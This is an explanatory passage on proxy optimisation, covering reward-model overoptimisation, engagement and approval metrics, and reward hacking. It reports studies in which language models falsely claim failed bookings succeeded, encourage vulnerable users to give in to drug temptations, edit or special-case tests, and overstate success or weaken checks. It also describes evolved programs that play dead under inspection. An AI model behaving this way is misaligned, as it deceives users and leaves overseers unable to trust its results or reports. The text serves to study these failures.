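The most influential measurements of this effect come from reward models trained on people's comparisons of a language model's answers. It is hard to measure how well a model performs after heavy optimisation, because people would have to judge many new answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's judgements, optimised against the proxies by choosing the best of *n* answers and by reinforcement learning, and then scored the results with the gold model.

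They measured how far each search had moved from the original model by its KL divergence. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that the new model gives answer *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the original model's probability of giving it, then:

KL divergence = sum over all answers of *P*(*x*) × log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it increases as the new model gives more answers that the original would rarely give. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For example, choosing the best of 100 answers produces a divergence of about 3.6 nats.

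The gold reward rose at first and then fell while the optimisation continued. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues described the curve with a formula in which *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model:

gain in gold reward = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

When *d* is small, the gain is positive. As *d* grows, the term with β eventually outweighs the one with α. The gain is greatest at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at *d* = e^(α/β), which is always e (about 2.72) times as far. If the formula still holds at that distance, training to about seven times the KL divergence that gives the greatest gain loses the whole gain.

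Gao and colleagues suggested in 2022 that some of the effect could be causal. If informative answers are both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising for it would produce longer answers that are no more informative. They did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial effects, because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the laws might not hold for models that were. The gold model was also only a stand-in for human judgement, so the curves don't directly show when people would have started to dislike the answers.

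Some methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues tested these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, and found that performance also rose and then fell. The 2022 formula fitted the results well. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

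In more recent experiments with rubrics by Yang and colleagues (2026), a stronger judge's score peaked and then declined while the training judge's score kept rising. The theory is still incomplete. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of human-style comparisons used to train their reward models but found no clear law for how this affects overoptimisation. The paper tries to work out how much performance is achievable with an imperfect reward, which is a more practical question for someone deciding whether to collect more comparisons.

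The available evidence doesn't strongly support heavy-tailed errors as an explanation for why optimising a proxy can defeat the goal. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a language model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also used an automated attack to search for text with an unusually high score. Using the best text it found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats.

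If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, more optimisation should keep helping, but Gao and colleagues found the opposite. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality. Features that earn an answer an undeserved high score, such as padding, may also make it worse. They acknowledge other possible explanations, including that a better attack would find heavier tails or that the OpenAI reward models Gao and colleagues used differ from open ones. The models Kwa and colleagues used are small and old by current standards, so the question remains open for newer ones.

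### Limiting the search

The simplest response to these problems is to stop optimising early. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured have a peak, and Mary's introduction is best at five lines of explanation. But the score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Someone has to measure the goal another way, for example by testing drafts on new readers, and this is usually expensive. Stopping early is a mistake when the only problem is independent, light-tailed noise. In that case, if Mary compares 10 drafts instead of 1,000, she can expect a goal value of 1.09 rather than 2.29.

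Another reply is to keep the system close to behaviour that people already know to be acceptable. When developers train language models on human preferences, they commonly have the algorithm maximise:

average score − β × KL divergence from the original model

Here β is a number the developers choose. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate, but it also prevents the model from improving much on behaviour that was mediocre to begin with. If the goal values of the original model's answers follow a standard normal distribution, a limit of 2 nats allows an average improvement of at most 2 standard deviations, even with a perfect objective. With errors as large as those in Mary's first example, the same limit allows about 1.4.

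The penalty can also fail to prevent reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues proved that, when the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a model behaves like the original nearly all the time and very rarely gives an answer with an enormous score.

Suppose again that the chance of a score above *x* is 1/*x*³. The original model then gives an answer that scores over 1,000 once in a billion times. A new model that gives such an answer once in a hundred times has an average score about 15 points higher, and diverges from the original by only 0.15 nats. If the new model instead gives an answer that scores over a million once in 100,000 times, the average score again rises by about 15 points, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. The new model therefore does much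 better on the training objective, although it behaves almost exactly like the original and is no real improvement for the user.

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would necessarily find such a policy, since many others also score highly. They think it more likely that both the score and the divergence would grow, in which case the user might still benefit. But they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

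Laidlaw and colleagues catch this trick with a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is the sum of (*P* − *Q*)² / *Q* over everything the system might do. They apply it to how often each policy visits each combination of situation and action. Because it divides by the original probability, *Q*, it grows very quickly when a system starts doing things that used to be extremely rare. In the example above, χ² is about 100,000 for the first new model and 100 million for the second, so the policy that looked closest to the original by KL divergence is by far the furthest away by χ².

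This measure also gives a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Then:

improvement in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × (improvement in proxy − √(1 − *r*²) × √χ²)

The proxy can be split into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Nobody knows what the remainder rewards, but a policy can't increase it by more than √χ² standard deviations, where χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the original. If *r*, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, is 0.8, and a new policy raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation with a √χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If √χ² is 2 for the same rise in the proxy, the lower bound becomes (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, so the new policy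 could be worse than the original.

The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of *r*, which requires measuring the true reward for a sample of ordinary behaviour. It also allows little improvement when the proxy is weak. The proxy can't rise by more than √χ², so with a correlation of 0.3 the penalty cancels at least 95% of any gain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework by using robust optimisation to look for policies that do well even in the worst case.

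Developers can also limit the score so that no single answer can receive an enormous one. This removes the heavy tail, and it works well enough in some video games, where researchers commonly limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. But sometimes extreme values reflect outcomes that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which a few very large gains and losses can matter more than everything else. If its reward treats every loss above a certain size as equally bad, the agent has no extra reason to avoid the losses that would ruin its owner.

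## Clicks, viewing time and ratings as measures of what users want

Mary could ask 20 strangers what they understood from her draft. A search engine or video service with millions of users can't do this for everything it shows, so it usually optimises for what people do. There is an argument that this is as good as optimising for the goal itself, because people choose what they want. On this view, someone who clicks on a link or watches a video to the end has shown that she wanted it, so a system that gets her to click and watch more must be giving her more of what she wants. Economists call the preferences they infer from choices "revealed preferences" and those that people report when asked "stated preferences".

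Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, state several assumptions behind this argument. They propose that a system learn its objective from logs of how people use it, because most users never leave feedback. They assume that users try to get as much value as they can, have a reason to keep using the system while they are getting some value, and are alike enough to share one idea of value. They also assume that people's actions implicitly signal satisfaction or frustration, with some noise. The argument further requires that behaviour still indicate value after a system has optimised for it.

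There is a good practical case for relying on behaviour, because designers are evidently poor judges of how people will respond and a log of what users did is a useful check on their guesses. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve.

### The same behaviour can mean success or failure

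Suppose Mary searches for how loud a hospital alarm is and finds the answer at the top of the results page. She goes back to her draft without clicking on anything. A search engine that counts clicks as successes would record a failure, and it could raise its score by hiding the answer behind a link. Mary would also leave without clicking if every result were useless. As Li and colleagues note, people stop using a system when they are satisfied or frustrated, and the log can look the same in both cases.

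The log of what people did can also be inaccurate. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which Microsoft added code that ran whenever someone clicked on a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, yet recorded clicks went up. Most sites record a click by sending a small request to a server, and some requests get lost when the browser moves on to the next page too soon. A delay gives them more time to arrive, so the count can rise even if nobody clicks more.

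The clearest example of misleading behaviour comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Its executives' two main long-term targets were Bing's share of all search queries and its revenue per search. During one experiment, a bug caused Bing to show some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the poor results made these relatively more relevant. If Bing had chosen between versions by these two numbers, it would have kept the bug.

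To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month. The bug might then have the following effects:

| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
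|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Poor results, at first | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Poor results, after some users lose patience | 8 | 2.2 | 17,600 |

The experiment's design fixes the number of users, so that number can't show which version is better. A better version should usually lower queries per session, because people want to finish their searches quickly, but a fall can also mean that they gave up. It should raise sessions per user, because satisfied people come back, and Bing made this measure a key part of how it judged experiments. Sessions per user is a better measure than total queries because frustration doesn't raise it as directly. But a user might come back in the afternoon because a search failed in the morning, or because Bing is the default on their office computer.

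More revenue isn't always a bad sign. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for the titles of Bing's advertisements. It raised revenue so much that it set off an automatic alert for suspiciously high figures, but the increase was real. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the layout did not significantly harm the main measures of user experience. Because revenue rose in both experiments, Bing needed other measures to tell the bug from the improvement.

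### When people choose what they would rather not

Bing's users were trying to get what they wanted, and Microsoft risked misreading their behaviour. A harder problem arises when people do things they don't want to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

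They model a user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective. Suppose Mary opens a video app to take a break. While she still wants a break, each clip is worth *v* to her on average. Each clip also takes time that she could have spent on something worth *W*. After each clip, there is a probability *q* that her reflective side wants another. There is also a probability *p* that the clip hooks her impulsive side, in which case she watches the next one whether she wants to or not. On average:

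clips per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare per session = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the clips she wants. If *q* is 0.8, she has a one in five chance of being done after each clip, so she wants five on average. The second term covers the clips she watches after that, which are worth nothing to her and each leave her worse off by *W*. If *p* is 0.75, she has a one in four chance of managing to stop after each clip, so stopping takes four clips on average. The last clip she wanted counts as the first of these four, so she watches an average of three that she didn't want.

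Mary's reflective side decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if a visit is worth it on average. In the table, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. In the third column, *v* is always 2. In the last column, clips that are harder to resist are also more enjoyable, with *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*.

| Chance that a clip hooks her (*p*) | Clips per session | Welfare if *v* stays the same | Welfare if *v* rises with *p* |
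|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 | 0 |

If *v* stays the same, every increase in *p* makes her sessions longer and leaves her worse off. When *p* reaches about 0.83, she watches ten clips and gains nothing from the visit. If *p* rises further, she quits. A company that tracked only session length would think it was making steady progress until she deleted the app.

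The company also can't tell from session length whether it is helping her. Suppose it makes its clips interesting for longer instead, so that *q* rises to 0.875 while *p* stays at 0. Her sessions again last eight clips, but now she wants all eight and her welfare is 8 instead of 2. The last column of the table shows that she is best off when *p* is 0.5, so removing everything that appeals to her impulses would be a mistake.

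Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users better off, but it still harms them because it treats their behaviour as their preference. Tracking return visits would help somewhat, because Mary's reflective side decides whether to come back. But in the model she comes back whether a visit is worth 5 to her or only 1, so her return shows only that the app is better than nothing.

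The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. Finding that out requires a measure of what people want other than engagement.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked people about the posts Twitter chose for them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

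The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's choices and the most recent tweets, measured in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How they felt about their own political opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
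| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But people preferred the algorithm's choices only very slightly overall, and for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones. If time on the site showed what people wanted, they should have clearly preferred the algorithm's choices. This is good evidence against treating time on the site as the goal. It isn't evidence that the algorithm served people badly in general, because they still slightly preferred its choices overall.

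Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten that scored highest. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's selection. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. The selection contained less hostility towards the participant's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

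Whether this is a fault depends on whose goal the ranking is meant to serve. The ranking did well at showing people what they say they want, but it needs an additional criterion if the goal is to reduce political hostility. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility to the other side, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

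This part of the study was exploratory, and there were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. They were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study measured reactions to individual tweets, and those reactions may not last. Guess and colleagues, who studied Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms for up to three months, found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents.

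### Training language models on approval

People usually rate a chatbot's answer within moments of reading it, before they have found out whether it was true or whether the advice worked. A rating still seems like better evidence than a click, because the person has judged what she got. Companies that offer chatbots can collect ratings, such as a thumbs-up, for free and train their models to get better ones.

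In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

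The measures OpenAI used to approve the update had the same weakness as the reward. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from the incident how much of the problem came from the ratings.

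An experiment at Meta isolates the effect better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
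|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the largest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye to people who hadn't finished. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

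Hearts had seemed a sensible choice because new users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Across ten earlier chatbots, none of them trained to earn hearts, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The model continued to predict correctly which version would get more hearts, but it couldn't predict whether a heart still meant that the chatbot had been useful. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase amounted to roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages, while the training changed the chatbot's tone for everyone. The helpfulness scores came from another reward model, so they are only indirect evidence that people got worse help.

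In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, on approval from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. They tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

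In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% were gullible and rewarded encouragement to give in. The model learned to encourage the gullible users and to behave properly with everyone else. This behaviour is hard to detect from average scores, and the model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

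Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward bad behaviour and acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Their results show that a system can learn in training to find and exploit such users where they exist, but not how many real people would approve of an answer that harms them.

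In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the user would end up with false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't her own, or act against her values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Separately, the researchers found people who had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

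This is the best evidence so far that real users approve of answers that may be bad for them. It is limited because most conversations get no rating and the researchers could usually see only the potential for harm. They also suggest that people may want to defer to an AI system, in which case the ratings would reflect a real preference.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines why approval has this effect. It proves that training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are more common among those its reward model scores highly than among its answers overall. Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a user's false claim, but 40% of its highest-scoring answers do. Training the model to produce more answers like the highest-scoring ones will then make it agree more often. A slight bias towards agreement in people's preferences is enough to cause this.

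Sycophancy may not start with training on users' approval, however. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one earlier study found it in models that had not yet been trained on preferences, while a test of OpenAI's models at the same stage did not. If some models are already sycophantic at that stage, removing thumbs-up ratings from their training would not be enough to stop it. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, describes how ratings fail to separate sympathy from agreement. A frightened person may want sympathy, but a model that learns from her approval can also learn to agree with her fears.

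A separate project at Meta tried to increase engagement itself. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found users' reactions too noisy to be the main reward, so they relied mostly on trained annotators' preferences. They also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions mainly to select training examples. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

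Nie and colleagues defined their goal as engagement, and they achieved it. Users may have benefited too, because the characters followed 84.8% of instructions, up from 59.2%. But we can't tell from the length of a conversation how much of it the user wanted, just as we can't tell from the total how many of her eight clips Mary wanted.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Stated preferences are also proxies for what users want, so a survey question needs as much checking for construct validity as any other measure before a system optimises for the answers. Mary can say that she wants to see more documentaries and never watch one, because her answer doesn't commit her to anything. She may answer as the person she would like to be. Participants in the Twitter study judged about 20 tweets one after another, which is unlike ordinary browsing, and Milli and colleagues can't rule out that some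 got tired of the questions. People's choices can be better evidence than their answers when they have to give something up to get what they choose.

Overriding behaviour can also be paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. This is plausible for the guest with the chips, but someone who watches silly videos for an hour after work may have meant to do that. A designer who is free to call any choice impulsive can overrule whatever he disapproves of. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues think AI systems can disempower people by substituting the systems' values for people's own, even with good intentions. Han and colleagues trained on hearts partly because the usual alternative is to follow annotators, who apply researchers' guidelines and may not care about the same things as users.

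These are strong objections to replacing users' choices with a designer's judgement, but they don't justify relying on clicks alone. A company can let users correct the measure themselves, for example by asking a small sample of them the next day whether they were glad they had watched a clip. It could use the answers to learn which clips lengthen sessions without making anyone better off. Kleinberg and colleagues think that even a small amount of extra data like this could help a platform work out what kind of content it has.

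People can also express a preference by making a choice in advance. If Mary sets a daily limit of five clips in the morning and tries to watch a sixth in the afternoon, her behaviour supports two conflicting conclusions about what she wants. The app has to favour one of them. If it stops her at five but lets her change the limit for the next day, it enforces her decision rather than the designer's.

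## Systems that meet the objective and miss the goal

Suppose Mary has a program revise Draft B to increase the number of correct answers to her four questions. The program adds a last line, "Remember: false alarms, dismissals, quieter, unchanged", and all 20 readers copy these words onto their answer sheets. The score rises from 68 to 80 out of 80, but nobody understands Hush any better.

This is reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming. Compared with what the system would otherwise have done, a piece of behaviour is reward hacking if:

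1. it gets a higher score;
2. it brings the user no closer to her goal, and may set her back; and
3. the system behaves this way because doing so raises the score.

The third condition doesn't require a plan. Training may have reinforced the behaviour because it scored well, or the system may have inferred during the task that it would score well. Mary can test whether the score is driving the behaviour by changing the questions and running the program again. If it is, the old line will disappear, and a new one that fits the new questions may take its place. This definition applies to a single act, whereas the definitions behind the theorems on hackable proxies concern a system's average results.

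### Other ways to miss a goal

Mary could also get a bad introduction without any hacking. The program might misread her notes and write that Hush turns dismissed alarms off. This is an honest mistake if the program would have written the sentence regardless of its effect on the score, and would correct it given the right information. The program may also write badly, in which case readers do badly on the test and the score correctly reflects the failure.

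Training can also teach a system to pursue something other than its objective. Suppose every paper the program trained on became clearer as it got shorter. The program may have learned to shorten text, and may cut the explanation from Mary's paper even though this lowers her comprehension score. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Rewriting the objective wouldn't help, because it already penalises what the program is doing.

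| Problem | Score | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | High | A better objective, or training that stops rewarding the hack |
| Honest mistake | High or low | Correct information |
| Lack of ability | Low | A more capable system |
| Goal misgeneralisation | High in training, often low on new cases | More varied training |

### A shortcut the user is glad of

A solution can be surprising without being a hack. If the program replaced Mary's paragraph with a small labelled diagram, and new readers could then answer questions they hadn't seen before, she would have what she wanted, in a way she hadn't considered. But it only counts as a success if she still approves once she knows how the program did it, because she might have been just as pleased with 80 out of 80 before she noticed the last line.

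Copying a known fix is harder to classify. On benchmarks like SWE-bench, the software's maintainers have already fixed each bug, and a model can sometimes find their fix and copy it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a review by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. A model acting as auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. A developer who only wanted the bug fixed would probably be glad to have the maintainers' fix, but the pass is useless to an evaluator who wants to know what the model can work out for itself. The behaviour and the score are the same in both cases, so whether copying counts as reward hacking depends on whose goal the score is supposed to serve.

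Researchers often define cheating by rules instead of by the user's goal. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) counts a model as hacking if it looks for information from after the task's starting point, but treats a fix that the model remembers from training as honest work. That is a reasonable standard of conduct, but it doesn't make the score informative, because a remembered fix is no better evidence of the model's ability than a copied one. Rules are easier to apply than the user's goal, but they can prohibit a shortcut that the user would welcome or permit one that is useless to her.

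### Two early cases

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The goal was to win the race, but the objective was the game's score, which increases when the boat hits targets along the course. The agent learned to loop through three of the targets repeatedly, which earned more points than finishing. The mismatch arose because OpenAI used the game's built-in score as the objective. That score presumably worked well enough for people, who would try to finish a race anyway, but the agent was trained only to earn points.

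*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases. In one, researchers were evolving a population of small self-copying programs, and their goal was to prevent mutations from making the programs copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and removed it if it reproduced too quickly. The objective was therefore, in effect, to reproduce slowly in the test. Mutants evolved that detected the test environment and "played dead" there, then reproduced quickly everywhere else. When the researchers removed the cues that distinguished the test, new mutants played dead at random, so some passed by luck.

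Mutation and selection were enough to produce this behaviour. The programs had no beliefs about inspectors, although a person who behaved this way would be deceiving one. Language models can acquire hacks in a similar way. Rogero describes how OpenAI used a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures, so the models trained with it mentioned them more often. OpenAI then trained further models on some of these answers, and the habit spread. This could have happened without any model noticing which answers the reward model scored higher.

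### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Hacks by newer language models often look more deliberate. In June 2025, METR reported how often a model hacked when different sentences were added to its instructions. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to approaches that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
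| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A request to take no shortcuts, because the script would help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

All the rates are multiples of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 attempts, and the differences between them may be due to chance. But none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour. Rates also depend heavily on the task. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking, notes that METR found reward hacking in only 18 of 789 attempts by GPT-5 on two sets of tasks. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of another set.

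It is usually hard to tell whether a model got its score honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this problem by taking tasks from two coding benchmarks and altering the tests to contradict the written instructions, so that no model could pass honestly. In the "one-off" versions, they changed one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" versions, they added a copy of a test with a different expected answer. They told the models to stop and point out any flawed tests, and not to edit the tests or shape the code to pass them, so any model that passes has disobeyed these instructions.

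GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off problems based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off problems from LiveCodeBench, which are smaller and self-contained. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls and returned a different answer the second time. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, much as AlphaEvolve had changed what the length of a list meant.

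How often the models cheated depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, both cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions only told them to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. With the strict instructions, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Letting models stop and ask for human help also reduced cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench problems, from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

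Even here, some cases are unclear. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to stop Django, a web framework, from using outdated option names, but the altered test required Django to give priority to an outdated one. The model wrote code that passed and said the code maintained "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented this justification or misunderstood the task. By the definition above, it was reward hacking only if the model made the change to pass the test.

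Newer models still cheat, at widely varying rates. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three models the LiveCodeBench versions of these problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. These models had tools for running code, unlike those in Zhong and colleagues' main LiveCodeBench test, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks models to rebuild whole programs, gave them internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of language models flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found rule-breaking on 12 of 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, but on none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

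Gui's results suggest that models cheat when a task is too hard for them. He gave models difficult problems from Linux and two other large projects, after removing the published fixes from the environment. Nearly every model searched for the fixes anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled, and the searches were concentrated on the hardest problems. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of problems that were originally easy. This is compatible with Gui's finding, because none of the impossible versions has an honest solution, and a model that understands the code sooner can also find a way around the test sooner. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because in Ghosh's experiments 16 of 55 cheats were already in the first version of the code, before the model had run any tests.

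Most of this evidence comes from tests, which may encourage behaviour that ordinary users rarely see. Rogero cites the research organisation Transluce, which analysed real coding sessions for cases where models overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, with flagrant or highly consequential cases in nearly 2% of sessions.

### How to score a cheat

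An evaluator who catches a model cheating still has to decide what to do with the result. METR had this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating:

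| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks. It cheats in four, and of the other six, it succeeds in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, so these tasks would be longer than the horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second, and shorter under the third.

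None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

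### What else a model learns when it learns to hack

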